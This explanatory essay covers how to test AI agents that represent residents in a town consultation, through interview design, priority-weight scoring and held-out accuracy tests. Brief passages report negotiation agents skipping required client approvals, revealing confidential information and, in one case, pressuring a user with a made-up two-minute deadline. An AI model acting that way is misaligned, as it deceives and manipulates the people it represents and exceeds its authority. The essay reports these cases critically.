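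Errors can also cancel out when reports are averaged. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* models an agent's report as a blend of what its citizen wants and the language model's estimate of what people want in general. Suppose Colin wants 40 parking spaces, Marta wants 10, and the model's estimate is 25. If each report is 60% citizen and 40% estimate, Colin's agent reports 34 and Marta's reports 16. The average is 25 with or without the distortion, so it shows no error, but the council would believe that the two are 18 spaces apart when they are 30 apart.

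In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) had language models fill in ballots for residents of Aarau, Switzerland, who were choosing local projects to fund. The researchers scored agreement by comparing projects two at a time. Individual AI ballots matched the residents' own only about 6% of the time in the actual vote and 28% in an earlier survey version. Yet the winning projects matched about 70% of the time under two proportional voting rules, which try to give each group of voters its fair share.

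Majumdar and colleagues present this as resilience, and for a town it may well be, but it is much less useful to a tester. The equal shares rule tends to fund cheap projects that need little support, and it kept 84% of the winners even when 80% of the voters were missing. If the result hardly depends on whether people vote, it can't show whether an agent voted as its citizen would have.

### Why reasons need their own test

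In a consultation, the contributions matter as well as the result. The council will read Vera's reasons and may reject the agents' favourite plan because of them. Jang and colleagues say that one purpose of deliberation is to bring out the arguments behind a disagreement, because this shows policymakers what is in dispute.

Two agents could both save the disabled bay but give different reasons. One says that Vera walks with a frame and can't manage the distance from round the corner, while the other says that she is tired of cyclists getting everything. If the payoff depends only on the plan, it is the same for both agents. But Vera would be furious with the second agent, and Marta, who lives on the same street, would have read its explanation.

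*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) studied a parallel problem in negotiation by having 17 models bargain over refunds, deposits and sales for simulated clients. Of the agreements they reached, 48% breached at least one duty to the client. Some models accepted terms below the client's limit, while others skipped a required approval or revealed something confidential. All of these agreements would have counted as successes if the only measure were whether a deal was completed.

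The payoff standard can count the public record as part of the outcome, so Vera could give a low payoff to any result that includes the remark about cyclists. But then the tester has to examine the wording again, because much of what had seemed irrelevant now affects Vera's payoff. Checking the agent's statements directly is simpler.

### Measuring positions, priorities and outcomes

The town should therefore measure positions, priority weights and outcomes separately, and publish separate scores.

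For positions, the tester compares what the agent submitted on each issue with Vera's own answer, and checks that she recognizes the reasons it gave. Held-out questions, which she has answered but the agent hasn't seen, help show whether it understands her or just repeats her. Red lines need a separate count, because an agent that gets nine positions out of ten right still represents her poorly if the tenth is the bay.

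The comparison also depends on which of Vera's answers the tester treats as correct. Researchers mostly use people's survey answers, as Fulay and colleagues observe, but people sometimes regret those answers. *To Mask or to Mirror* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) compared AI groups with 748 people electing leaders. Some models reproduced the human groups' biases, while others hid them and tried to compensate. An agent that leaves out a prejudice Vera expressed in a survey would be inaccurate by the survey standard, but she might prefer the omission. Vera should confirm her reference answers before anyone scores the agent against them.

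Priority weights are easier to score. Suppose Vera gives 40% to parking, 30% to the cycle lane, 20% to delivery hours and 10% to trees, but her agent acts as if all four mattered equally. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 percentage points, which add up to 40. The distance between the two sets of weights is half that sum, or 20. For weights p and q, the formula is ½ Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|. It halves the sum because every point one issue gains is a point another loses, so the sum counts each move twice. A distance of 20 means that 20% of the total weight would have to move between issues to turn the agent's weights into Vera's. The distance ranges from 0, when the weights are identical, to 100, when no issue gets weight in both sets.

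*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) subtracts this distance from 100 to get a similarity score, 80 here, and uses it to measure each agent's influence. Freeman and colleagues do not halve the sum, so the same pair would be 40 percentage points apart on a scale that runs to 200. Published figures are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same version of the measure.

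A single distance can conceal very different mistakes:

| Issue | Vera | Agent that treats all issues alike | Agent that gets her order wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 40 | 25 | 30 |
| Cycle lane | 30 | 25 | 40 |
| Delivery hours | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| Trees | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Distance from Vera | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The first agent knows nothing about what Vera cares about, while the second thinks the cycle lane matters more to her than parking. The town should publish the difference on each issue next to the total. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) gives a practical reason for doing this. When groups decided how to divide money between charities, AI facilitators shifted money toward particular charities, although the overall level of agreement didn't change significantly.

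The equal split is also a useful baseline. It is only 20 points from Vera's weights but 75 from those of a resident who cares about a single issue, so an agent with no information about residents will score fairly well in a town of moderates. An agent's distance is informative only if it is clearly smaller than the equal split's distance from the same resident. Weights also can't express a red line. Raising Vera's parking weight to 100% wouldn't protect the bay, because the agent could still trade it for 20 ordinary spaces, and it would leave no weight for anything else she wants.

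To measure outcomes, the tester runs the consultation's rule once with Vera's own answers and once with her agent's, keeping everyone else's contributions the same. If the rule is a median or a mean, this takes seconds, so the tester can try several rules and many groups of neighbours. The tester should also replace all the citizens' answers with their agents' at once, since errors that are harmless in one agent may add up when every agent makes them. If the process includes a discussion, each run costs more and the result varies between runs, and a small town will manage only a few.

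Vera can then read the two resulting plans, without knowing which came from her agent, and say whether she would accept each. Her answer replaces the payoff model that Jarrett and colleagues had to rely on. If she accepts both plans but the agent had her priorities wrong, the agent was lucky or the rule tolerated its error, and the town shouldn't count on either next time. If the agent had her positions and priorities right and she still rejects its plan, the tester should check what the agent conceded during the discussion.

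## Finding out what the citizen wants

A tester can compare the agent with Vera's own answers only if someone has asked her the right questions. Her agent asks most of them in an interview, and it will have to guess at whatever the interview leaves out. The interview's designer must decide which topics it covers, how far the questions adapt to her answers, how to get her to weigh one thing against another, and how to store the result.

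### A general interview or one about the street

A single long interview about her life and values, though convenient for Vera, may not tell her agent enough to speak for her in every consultation. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each on general psychological themes. The participants then decided what they would do in 25 everyday dilemmas with no correct answer, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices from the transcripts. It scored 40.0%, compared with 39.2% when it had no information about the person and 40.7% for a rule that always picked the other participants' most common answer.

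To find out why, the researchers had another model examine the wrong predictions on the multiple-choice questions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favored the person's choice over the alternatives. The interviews did reveal something about character. Adding the follow-up questions raised the rate at which GPT-5 identified people's personality type from 33% to 54%. But an agent can know that Vera is cautious and independent without knowing what she thinks of the cycle lane.

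The sample was small, and general interviews work better for questions close to the topics they covered. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) discuss an earlier project that interviewed more than a thousand Americans for two hours each. The interviews predicted people's survey answers better than demographic details did, but Deng, Liu and colleagues note that they had covered many of the same areas of life as the survey. Vera's agent should therefore interview her about Mill Street. It can still use what it already knows about her to choose questions, and Low and colleagues suggest using an agent's memory to look for gaps and contradictions.

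### Fixed or adaptive questions

An adaptive interviewer chooses each question based on the previous answers. Deng and colleagues compared this with fixed questions in interviews with homeowners about windows and doors. An AI interviewer asked 139 people follow-up questions, while another 154 people answered a fixed list. The adaptive interviews were longer and covered more themes, but models of each person built from them predicted that person's reactions to real advertisements and marketing claims no better than models built from the fixed interviews. Su and colleagues also found no reliable difference between adaptive and fixed follow-up questions among 26 people who answered both.

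Interviews also serve purposes other than prediction. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports that AI-led interviews bring out considerations and arguments that even a comprehensive standard questionnaire misses. The council wants to read Vera's reasons, and an interviewer limited to a fixed list of questions can't ask her to explain an unexpected remark.

Adaptive questions also depend on the model that asks them. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) finds that models tend to pursue different information, which shapes the sequence of questions. If Marta's agent asks about street lighting and Colin's doesn't, the council can't conclude that only Marta cares about it. Every resident should therefore answer the same core questions before any follow-ups.

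Anthis and colleagues used a short script of this kind. The agent listed four spending priorities, asked how to divide 100% of a budget among them, and then asked two follow-up questions, one at a time. The script did not allow the agent to ask for percentages in the follow-ups. In a sample transcript, the interviewee talks at length about accountability and paper trails without giving a number, and the agent thanks them and ends the interview. The missing percentages did little harm in the experiment with human participants, since a separate survey collected them, but on Mill Street the agent would need to ask again.

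### How thirty students trained their agents

The students in the Stanford class mentioned earlier had to invent their own interviewing methods. Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, who ran the class, first had them vote yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without revealing that these votes would later serve as a test. In class, the students talked to Claude about how they would vote, and the software saved their answers in a file that each agent received with its instructions. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes five approaches:

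- One student noticed after about twenty questions that the agent kept returning to subjects she had already covered. She told it to ask ten rapid questions that she would find hard.
- Another had the agent challenge his answers and periodically summarize what it had learned, so that he could react to the summaries.
- A third answered only five questions, but explained the rule behind each answer, the evidence to use, and the exceptions.
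- A fourth let the agent lead for ten questions, then asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on everything else. It replied that he wanted transparency more than restrictions, which was right, though he had never put it that way.
- A fifth had Claude read the newsletters she followed and write a "constitution" of her values from them.

On average, the agents matched 62% of their students' votes, compared with 50% for coin flips. The two agents that matched all ten votes belonged to the student who asked for hard questions and the one who wanted a debate.

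Coin flips produce a perfect score only once in 1,024 attempts, so luck alone is a poor explanation for two perfect scores. But the trial can't rank the methods. The students chose their own methods, and someone who enjoys defending his opinions may have more consistent opinions to predict. With only ten votes, an agent that is right 80% of the time will score seven or less in about a third of such tests, so one student's result is weak evidence about her method. Coin flips are also a low standard, because if most of the class voted alike on most proposals, an agent could have beaten 62% by copying the majority and ignoring its student.

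The methods are still worth using, especially the fourth student's two questions, which take a minute and reveal a wrong assumption before the agent acts on it.

### From positions to priority weights

Vera and Marta might both tell their agents that they support the cycle lane, although Marta would give up a lot for it and Vera wouldn't. To capture this difference, the German election survey used in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) has separate questions about a person's position and how important the issue is to them, on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate change. But people can rate every issue as very important, so the agent has to make Vera choose to learn what she would give up.

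*Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes two standard kinds of question. A value query asks how much an outcome is worth to someone, and a comparison query asks which of two outcomes they prefer. People usually find comparisons easier, but an agent needs numbers to weigh a package of changes. It can get them from value queries and check them with comparisons.

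Take Nadia, a nurse who walks home along Mill Street after late shifts. When her agent asks what the council's list has left out, she adds night-time safety. The agent then describes the worst and best realistic result on each issue and asks which improvement she would choose if she could have only one. She chooses safety, which gets 100 points. She scores the other improvements against it, giving parking 60 and loading bays 40, and nothing else matters to her. Each weight is the score divided by the total of 200:

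| Issue | Worst realistic result | Best realistic result | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night-time safety | Dark between the shops and the bus stop | Lit along its whole length | 100 | 50% |
| Parking | 10 spaces | 40 spaces | 60 | 30% |
| Loading bays | None | Two | 40 | 20% |

These weights imply that good lighting is worth as much to Nadia as the best results on parking and loading combined. The agent can check this by asking whether she would rather have a well-lit street with 10 spaces and no loading bays, or a dark one with 40 spaces and two bays. If the weights are right, she should find it hard to choose. If she immediately picks the lit street, the weight on safety should be above 50%.

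The weights also depend on how much the plans differ on each issue. Suppose the council decides to light the whole street under every plan, so the plans differ on safety only in how bright the lamps are. Nadia might score that difference at 20. The total falls to 120, and the weights become about 17% for safety, 50% for parking and 33% for loading bays. She cares about safety as much as before, but the choice of plan now affects it less. An agent that kept the old weights would give up parking for slightly brighter lamps.

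The agent should ask about red lines separately, because weights can't express them. It could ask Nadia whether she would reject a plan over the lighting, however good the rest of it was. People say "never" quite easily, so if she says yes, the agent should test her answer with a tempting offer, such as a dark street with free parking outside her door. If she would take the offer, lighting is a high priority rather than a red line. If she refuses, the agent should write down exactly what she would reject, because "safety" is too vague to check a plan against.

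Su and colleagues recommend short scenarios that resemble the actual decision and force a trade-off, along with questions about what people have done rather than what they admire. For instance, the agent could ask Vera what she did the last time somebody parked in her bay. The advice is sensible but still unproven. Their own fixed follow-up questions, including one about a forced compromise, didn't improve the predictions, and they conclude that such questions must be closer to the decision.

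### When the citizen has no view

Sometimes Vera can't answer because she doesn't know enough about the options. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) distinguish preferences that people can state when asked, preferences they discover by looking at examples, and preferences they can form only after an explanation. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and nobody could answer every question directly. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

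Vera knows whether she needs her parking bay on Mill Street. But she may need photographs of a street without kerbs before she can judge one, and an explanation of how parked cars block the view at a crossing. Language models were poor at giving this kind of help in a shopping test with simulated customers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when given the customer's full preferences, but after five turns of conversation the customer ended up with the right item only 28% of the time. Newer models may well do better. A town could also prepare the photographs and explanations itself, so that agents don't have to improvise them.

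If Vera still gives no view after an explanation, the agent should record that without assuming why. She may understand the kerb question and not care about the answer, in which case the agent can concede the point freely. If she hasn't made up her mind, conceding could lose her something she later wants. She may also have a view that she prefers to keep private. The interview should offer all three as answers, because a form with only "yes", "no" and "don't know" doesn't distinguish between them.

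### Choosing the next question

Residents' patience is likely to limit the agent's questions more than money will. Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, in *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*, warn of "elicitation fatigue" and recommend asking some questions during the negotiation, once the agent can tell which answers matter. In the study of homeowners, the platform fee for a half-hour AI interview was $20, while a professional interviewer would have cost about $150.

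Research on automated negotiation provides a rule for deciding when to ask the user a question. In *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, Baarslag and Kaisers (2017) calculate a question's value as the difference between the best result the agent can expect after hearing the answer and the best it can expect now. The agent asks only if that value outweighs the bother to the user.

Suppose Vera's agent has to support either a plan that keeps the kerbs or one that levels the street. On a scale from 0 to 100, the plan with kerbs is worth 60 to her. The level street would be worth 80 if the step is her main problem, but only 20 if she is more afraid of vans on the pavement. The agent assigns these equal probability, so the level street is worth 50 on average. Without asking, it would support the kerbs and expect 60. If it asks, it can support the level street when that is worth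 80 and the kerbs otherwise, for an average of 70. Asking therefore adds 10 points on average, and the agent should ask if the interruption would bother Vera by less than that.

If the plan with kerbs were worth 85 instead, the agent would support it whatever she said about the level street. The question would then be worth nothing, even though the agent would be just as uncertain about her answer.

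In simulated negotiations, Baarslag and Kaisers compared their agent with one that always asked the question expected to halve its uncertainty. Their agent got better results however heavily questions were penalized, although the simulated users always answered truthfully. In *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation*, Magra, Baarslag and Spreij look for the queries that reduce uncertainty most. That approach has some merit in a consultation, where the agent has to explain Vera's position as well as choose a plan. An answer that leaves her vote unchanged may still give the council a reason it hadn't considered.

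A more serious problem is that an agent that followed the rule strictly would ask Vera less about demands her neighbours are likely to reject, and the council needs to hear those too. In an example that Baarslag and Kaisers work through, a question becomes more valuable as the other side becomes more likely to accept the offers it concerns. This makes sense for an energy contract, because there is little point in refining an offer that nobody will take. In a consultation, the agent should ask every resident about red lines at the start and use the rule only for the remaining questions. Vera can limit those herself, for example to three a week.

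### Storing the answers

Vera could edit a free-text memory like Habermolt's, but she couldn't tell which sentence led to which contribution. Low and colleagues now favour a structured memory of separate entries that users can inspect, correct and trace. They also found that agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions, so simply saving more text is unlikely to help.

An entry for Vera might contain the issue (disabled bay), her position (keep it outside the door), its status (red line), the date, and her own words: "I can't carry shopping from round the corner." The agent can check a plan against her position and quote her when somebody asks why she holds it. The entry needs both the structured fields and the quote, because the fields alone would lose her reason and the agent could too easily overlook the red line in free text.

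The record should also keep her concrete choices, such as the one between the two versions of Nadia's street. Deng and colleagues found that giving a model a person's response to one similar task improved its predictions of how that person would rate new material.

### When to ask again and when to abstain

Before it speaks on an issue, the agent has to judge whether it knows enough. Low and Duys want agents to recognize when they have a real basis for speaking and when they are guessing. This is harder than checking whether the memory contains something relevant. When Su and colleagues had a model read the transcripts without seeing anyone's choices, it found relevant evidence for about half of the decisions. In those cases, the option it thought the evidence favoured matched the person's actual choice only 35% of the time. Predicting the most common answer among the other participants would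 have been right 48% of the time.

Vera's agent should therefore look for an answer about the kerbs themselves, because it can't infer her view of them from her remark that she dislikes change. Her mandate already requires it to ask about anything new. It should also ask again if two of her answers conflict, or if a change in the plans has made her old weights unreliable. It should ask before accepting anything close to a red line, even if it is confident of her answer, and even if her three questions have been used up.

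If Vera doesn't reply, the agent abstains on that issue and continues with the others. Anthis and colleagues instructed their agents never to invent positions for people who had given little input, but let them say what they thought the person would want. Such a guess is honest as long as it is labelled as a guess. But a consultation summary could easily omit the label and present the guess as Vera's view, so leaving it out is safer.

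An agent can also ask in the wrong way. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) includes a negotiation in which an agent told its user that it would finalize a deal unless the user objected within two minutes, a time limit the agent had made up. The consultation software should display the real deadline itself, and an agent should never treat silence as consent.

### Whether interviews shape the views they collect

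If Vera had no view on kerbs until her agent explained them, the agent helped create the view it reports. Hall, Fleming and Mayhew noticed this in class. Sometimes Claude put into words a principle that felt right to the students, but at other times it seemed to do their thinking for them.

Conversation with an AI can change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked with models trying to persuade them. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a fixed message, and those with GPT-4.5 were 52% more persuasive. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. An AI interviewer isn't meant to persuade anyone, so its influence is probably smaller, but the experiment shows how much influence a badly designed or dishonest one could have.

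The evidence from actual representatives is harder to interpret. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points after agents had interviewed and represented them, and by 15.4 points after taking part in a discussion themselves. The first figure covers the whole process, so the interview may account for only part of it. Some of the change may also be noise, since people rarely divide a budget the same way twice.

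Wording can affect a citizen's answer even without an argument. Baarslag and colleagues note that people's preferences can reverse depending on whether they see an outcome as a gain or a loss. "The street keeps 25 parking spaces" and "the street loses 15 of its 40 parking spaces" describe the same plan, but Colin may well answer differently depending on which he reads. He is also unlikely to notice the influence. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* rated the AI interviewer above the midpoint for impartiality. That is good for acceptance, but respondents can't judge questions the interviewer never asked.

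A paper questionnaire has the same problem with wording, and it can't correct a misunderstanding. A change of mind isn't always a fault, since people are supposed to learn something when they deliberate. Vera may reasonably change her view of the level street after learning that it would have a protected walking strip, but it would be worrying if she changed it because the agent mentioned falls three times. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens state their opinions before and after balanced briefings and discussion, as an outside standard. It tests whether conversations with six AI models change people's attitudes in the same way. This comparison can help a town choose a model, but it can't settle whether one resident's change of mind was reasonable, and there has been no deliberative poll on Mill Street.

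The town can take some precautions of its own. The agent should record Vera's first answer before it explains anything, and the explanation should come from a short text that both supporters and opponents of the plan have checked. The town could word the parking question as a gain for half of the residents and as a loss for the other half. If the two groups answer very differently, the council should place little weight on either set of answers. The council can also compare how far residents' views moved with each company's agent. If all of one company's users moved toward the cycle lane and no other residents did, the council should examine that company's questions.

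Vera should see her first and last answers side by side, preferably a day later, and decide which one the agent may use. If she can't say why she changed her mind, the agent should record that she is undecided.

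## Testing the agent against the citizen's own answers

Vera's agent can repeat every answer she has approved and still be bad at guessing her views on new proposals. A held-out test estimates how accurate those guesses would be. The tester asks Vera some questions, hides her answers from the agent, asks the agent to predict them, and counts the matches.

### Running the test

Vera should answer the held-out questions before the agent interviews her. If she answered them afterwards, she might repeat ideas she picked up from the agent, which would raise its score without making it a better representative. But if she answers first and then genuinely changes her mind during the interview, the change will count as the agent's mistake. The tester can repeat some of the questions a week or two later to detect such changes.

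After the interview, the tester asks the agent the same questions that Vera answers, with the same wording and answer options. The tester has to choose them carefully. The interview covered the disabled bay, so asking whether the bay should stay only tests the agent's memory. Asking whether Vera would accept a bay across the road, next to a new zebra crossing, tests whether the agent understood why she wants the bay.

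Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) note in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that the data from the project with two-hour interviews aren't public, so outsiders can't check how much its test questions overlapped with the interviews. Famous questions are also risky. Peng and colleagues' models of individuals showed a strong default effect, the tendency to keep whatever option is preselected, in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the language model had read about the classic experiment. The town should therefore write its own questions about its street.

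The test must also let the agent say it would ask Vera, since her mandate requires it to ask when it is unsure. Suppose it answers 30 of 50 questions, gets 27 right, and would ask her about the other 20. It has answered 60% of the questions, with 90% accuracy. The town needs both figures, because an agent could reach 100% accuracy by answering only the easiest question.

### What a good score has to beat

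Suppose instead that the agent answers all 50 yes-or-no questions and matches Vera on 40. Coin flips would match her on about 25. But if most residents agree on most of the questions, an agent that copied the majority might match her on 35, and one that knew only her age and that she walks with a frame might match her on 38. In that case, the interview added only two matches beyond what those two facts provided.

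Vera won't answer the same questions identically every time either. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues asked over 2,000 Americans more than 500 questions, and repeated earlier tasks in the last round to measure how consistent people were. Digital twins of these people scored 72% on held-out answers, which was 88% of the score people achieved against their own earlier answers. This implies that people scored about 82%.

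A ratio like this corrects for human inconsistency but makes weak agents look good, because it gives credit for everything a simple guess would have got right. If Vera matches herself on 46 of the 50 questions, her agent reaches 87% of her own consistency, and the guess from her age and walking frame already reaches 83%. A more informative figure is the share of the remaining gap that the agent closes:

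(agent's score − best simple guess) / (Vera's own consistency − best simple guess)

Here it is (40 − 38) / (46 − 38), or a quarter.

An agent can match the citizen's answers more often than she repeats them herself. Suppose she has a settled view on every question but gives the opposite answer one time in ten, through haste or misreading. Her answers from two sittings will then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while an agent that always gave her settled view would match either sitting 90% of the time. An agent that scores above her own consistency may be very good, but the tester should first check that it didn't have access to her answers.

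### Predicting Brazilians' policy choices

The 2024 Brazilian study by Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo was an early test of AI agents against a political guess, the "bundle rule" that people always side with their own camp's candidate. The volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs drawn from 67 policies.

The best of the six models predicted 77% of the choices correctly, and three others about 70%. For left-wing volunteers and policies from Lula's programme, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. The models did better than the rule in 21 of 24 such comparisons. When both policies came from the same programme, the rule could not distinguish between them, but the models were still right 65% to 77% of the time.

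The bundle rule is fairly easy to beat, because some policies are popular on both sides. A rule that always picked the more popular of the two policies would probably be harder to beat. The models also had only personal details about the people in the test half, so the 77% is the accuracy of the kind of demographic guess that Vera's agent has to beat. All six models predicted left-wing volunteers more accurately than centrists and conservatives, and college-educated volunteers more accurately than the rest, even after the researchers balanced the training data.

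### What hundreds of personal answers added

Peng and colleagues tested whether detailed personal data improves on such a guess. In their study, 1,784 people from the Twin-2K-500 panel took part in 19 new sub-studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a particular article. Each person's twin answered the same questions. The twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with all of that person's earlier answers, including 14 demographic details.

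The researchers scored each twin's accuracy by how close its answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which is high when people who give higher answers tend to have twins that give higher answers too.

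| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The difference in accuracy between the last two rows is small enough to be chance. The correlation improved but remained weak. For an example of how correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't, suppose Vera rates the safety of a street without kerbs at 2 out of 7 and a neighbour of the same age rates it at 4. A demographic guess might give 3 for both. A model with more data might give 3 for Vera and 5 for the neighbour. Each answer is still off by one, but the second model correctly ranks Vera as more worried. That would help a council find the worried residents, but Vera's agent would still overstate how safe she thinks the street is.

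On average, the twins' answers were about twice as far from the real person's answers as they were from the answers of a model given only the person's demographics. The correlation was lower on political outcomes and on questions where one answer is more socially respectable. The second weakness could matter on Mill Street, because Colin may have a selfish reason for opposing the cycle lane and his agent may give the council a more respectable one.

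Changing the model didn't help much. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, but the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on a panel of Dutch households. The models were given people's answers from before 2023 and tested on answers from 2023 onwards. In the larger of two tasks, GPT-5.4 matched 48% of answers exactly without any information about the person. With 34 background details, the three models matched between 49% and 52%. The best set-up, which added a summary of the person's past answers and the past answers most relevant to each question, reached 54%.

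These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to build a representative from old survey data, but less so for an agent that has interviewed Vera about Mill Street, because much of the personal data in both studies had little to do with the test questions. Deng and colleagues used interviews and test materials that were both about windows and doors, and found that interviews can improve predictions over demographic details alone. Vera's agent may well do better than the twins did, but the town has to include the demographic guess in its test to find out.

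### A benchmark for groups

*The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* describes a benchmark introduced in 2025 by the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that collects public input on AI. A model receives a demographic profile and some of that group's real survey answers, then predicts how the group will divide on a question the model hasn't seen. For example, it might learn that 70% of young urban American women find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable, and have to predict their views on bonds with chatbots. The tester compares the predicted percentages with the real ones. The data come from the organization's Global Dialogues, which consulted over 10,000 people in more than 70 countries in 2025.

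The framework tests whether a model predicts groups accurately, adjusts to new information about them, and does equally well for different populations. That could help the town choose a model. But a model could correctly predict that 80% of women over 70 want to keep the disabled bays and still be wrong about what Vera wants. The organization planned a public leaderboard of models. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of 2025, gives no scores and lists use of the framework across more regions as work for 2026.

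The Collective Intelligence Project has also proposed a test for individuals, the "Volitional Turing Test", in *There will soon be millions of AI agents working on our behalf*. An agent passes if a person can't distinguish its decisions from those she would have made herself. This is a useful addition to a held-out test because Vera can object to a decision that no question anticipated. It shouldn't replace the held-out test, because people can talk themselves into a decision once they see it with a good explanation.

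### How many questions are enough

A short test says very little about one agent. If the true rate of correct answers is unknown and the agent gets a share p of n questions right, a standard 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 8 correct answers out of 10, the interval is about 49% to 94%, so an agent with that score could be excellent or no better than a coin flip. The Stanford class, whose agents averaged 62%, tested each one on only ten votes. For 40 correct out of 50, the interval is about 67% to 89%. The agent is then probably better than a coin flip, but it may be no better than an agent that copies the majority and gets 70%. Vera's agent would need 42 correct out of 50 for the lower end of its interval to exceed 70%.

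The tester can learn more from the same questions by looking at those where the agent and the simple guess differ. Suppose the agent gives Vera's answer on 40 questions, the majority answer matches hers on 35, and both are right on 31. Then only the agent is right on 9 questions, and only the majority answer is right on 4. If neither were better, the agent would be right on at least 9 of these 13 by luck about 13% of the time, so the result is encouraging but doesn't prove that the agent is better.

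Few residents will answer 50 questions just to test an agent. The town can instead ask 100 residents ten questions each and pool the 1,000 results. This is enough to judge the system as a whole, though it is less informative than 1,000 independent answers, because an agent that has misunderstood its resident will tend to get several questions wrong together. Vera can't tell from the pooled score whether her own agent is one of the bad ones. Her ten questions are more useful for correcting it. If the agent misses one about crossing the road, it should interview her again about crossings, whatever its total score.

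### Matching choices with the wrong priorities

Yes-or-no questions can also miss an agent's mistakes. The agent described earlier puts the cycle lane ahead of parking and trees ahead of delivery hours, while Vera ranks both pairs the other way round. If the tester asks whether she would like better parking, a cycle lane, longer delivery hours and more trees, Vera and the agent will both say yes to all four. The agent will score 100%, but the council could still end up with a plan that suits her badly.

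Izquierdo Garcia, Ureña-Pliego and colleagues (2026), in *My Digital Twin Walks the City*, found something similar with real streets. They had 30 people and their personalized agents choose routes through a city from the same street-level images and tag the visual reasons for each choice. The agents agreed with their people moderately well, with a kappa of 0.377 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But in 49% of decisions, the person and the agent had no reason in common. The agents also gave safety too little weight. An agent like this would pick the same route as Nadia, the nurse who walks home after late shifts, if the prettier street was also the better lit one.

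To expose such errors, the held-out questions have to force a choice between issues. The tester could ask whether Vera would rather have better parking and no cycle lane, or the lane and no improvement in parking. She would choose parking, and the agent with the wrong order would choose the lane. Asking about parking against trees wouldn't help, because Vera and the agent both rank parking above trees. The tester should pick pairs that people with different priorities would answer differently, and include some pairs whose issues are close in importance. Asking Vera and the agent for a one-sentence reason for each answer makes a lucky match easier to spot.

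### Groups that an average hides

Suppose 100 residents take the test and 20 of them depend on the disabled bays. The agents correctly predict the views of 76 of the other 80 residents on keeping the bays, but only 10 of the 20 who depend on them. Overall accuracy looks respectable at 86%, but it is only 50% among the people most affected, which is no better than guessing. If all 20 want to keep the bays and 10 of their agents report the opposite, the council will believe that disabled residents are evenly divided.

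A model can predict most individual votes correctly and still misjudge how groups voted. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had two models predict how respondents to American election surveys had voted in 2012, 2016 and 2020. For 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 85% of individual votes right, and its estimate of the overall Democratic share was 3 percentage points off. But its estimate was almost 11 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women, so the predicted gap between the sexes was more than three times the real one.

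Asking Claude repeatedly didn't help, because it gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of respondents. An instruction to avoid under-representing the voter's racial or ethnic community increased the errors, roughly doubling Claude's largest error for any racial group for 2020, from 12 to 26 points. Leaving out the voter's gender cut Claude's largest error for either sex by 42%, and leaving out education cut the largest error for any education group by 64%, with little change in accuracy. But leaving out race raised the average error across racial groups by about 40%.

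These models had a short profile of each voter and no interview. Even so, the town shouldn't give agents demographic details by default. It can run the test with and without each detail and keep those that reduce the errors.

For every group, the town should publish the agents' accuracy and the direction of their errors, measured as the percentage of agents in favour minus the percentage of residents in favour. It also has to choose which groups to compare. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Jia and colleagues found no large differences by gender, age or household type, but the models were least accurate for people who gave unusual answers. Checking only age and gender could therefore miss the residents whom the agents represent least accurately. On Mill Street, the town should compare people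 who use the disabled bays with people who don't, and residents who usually side with the majority with those who seldom do.

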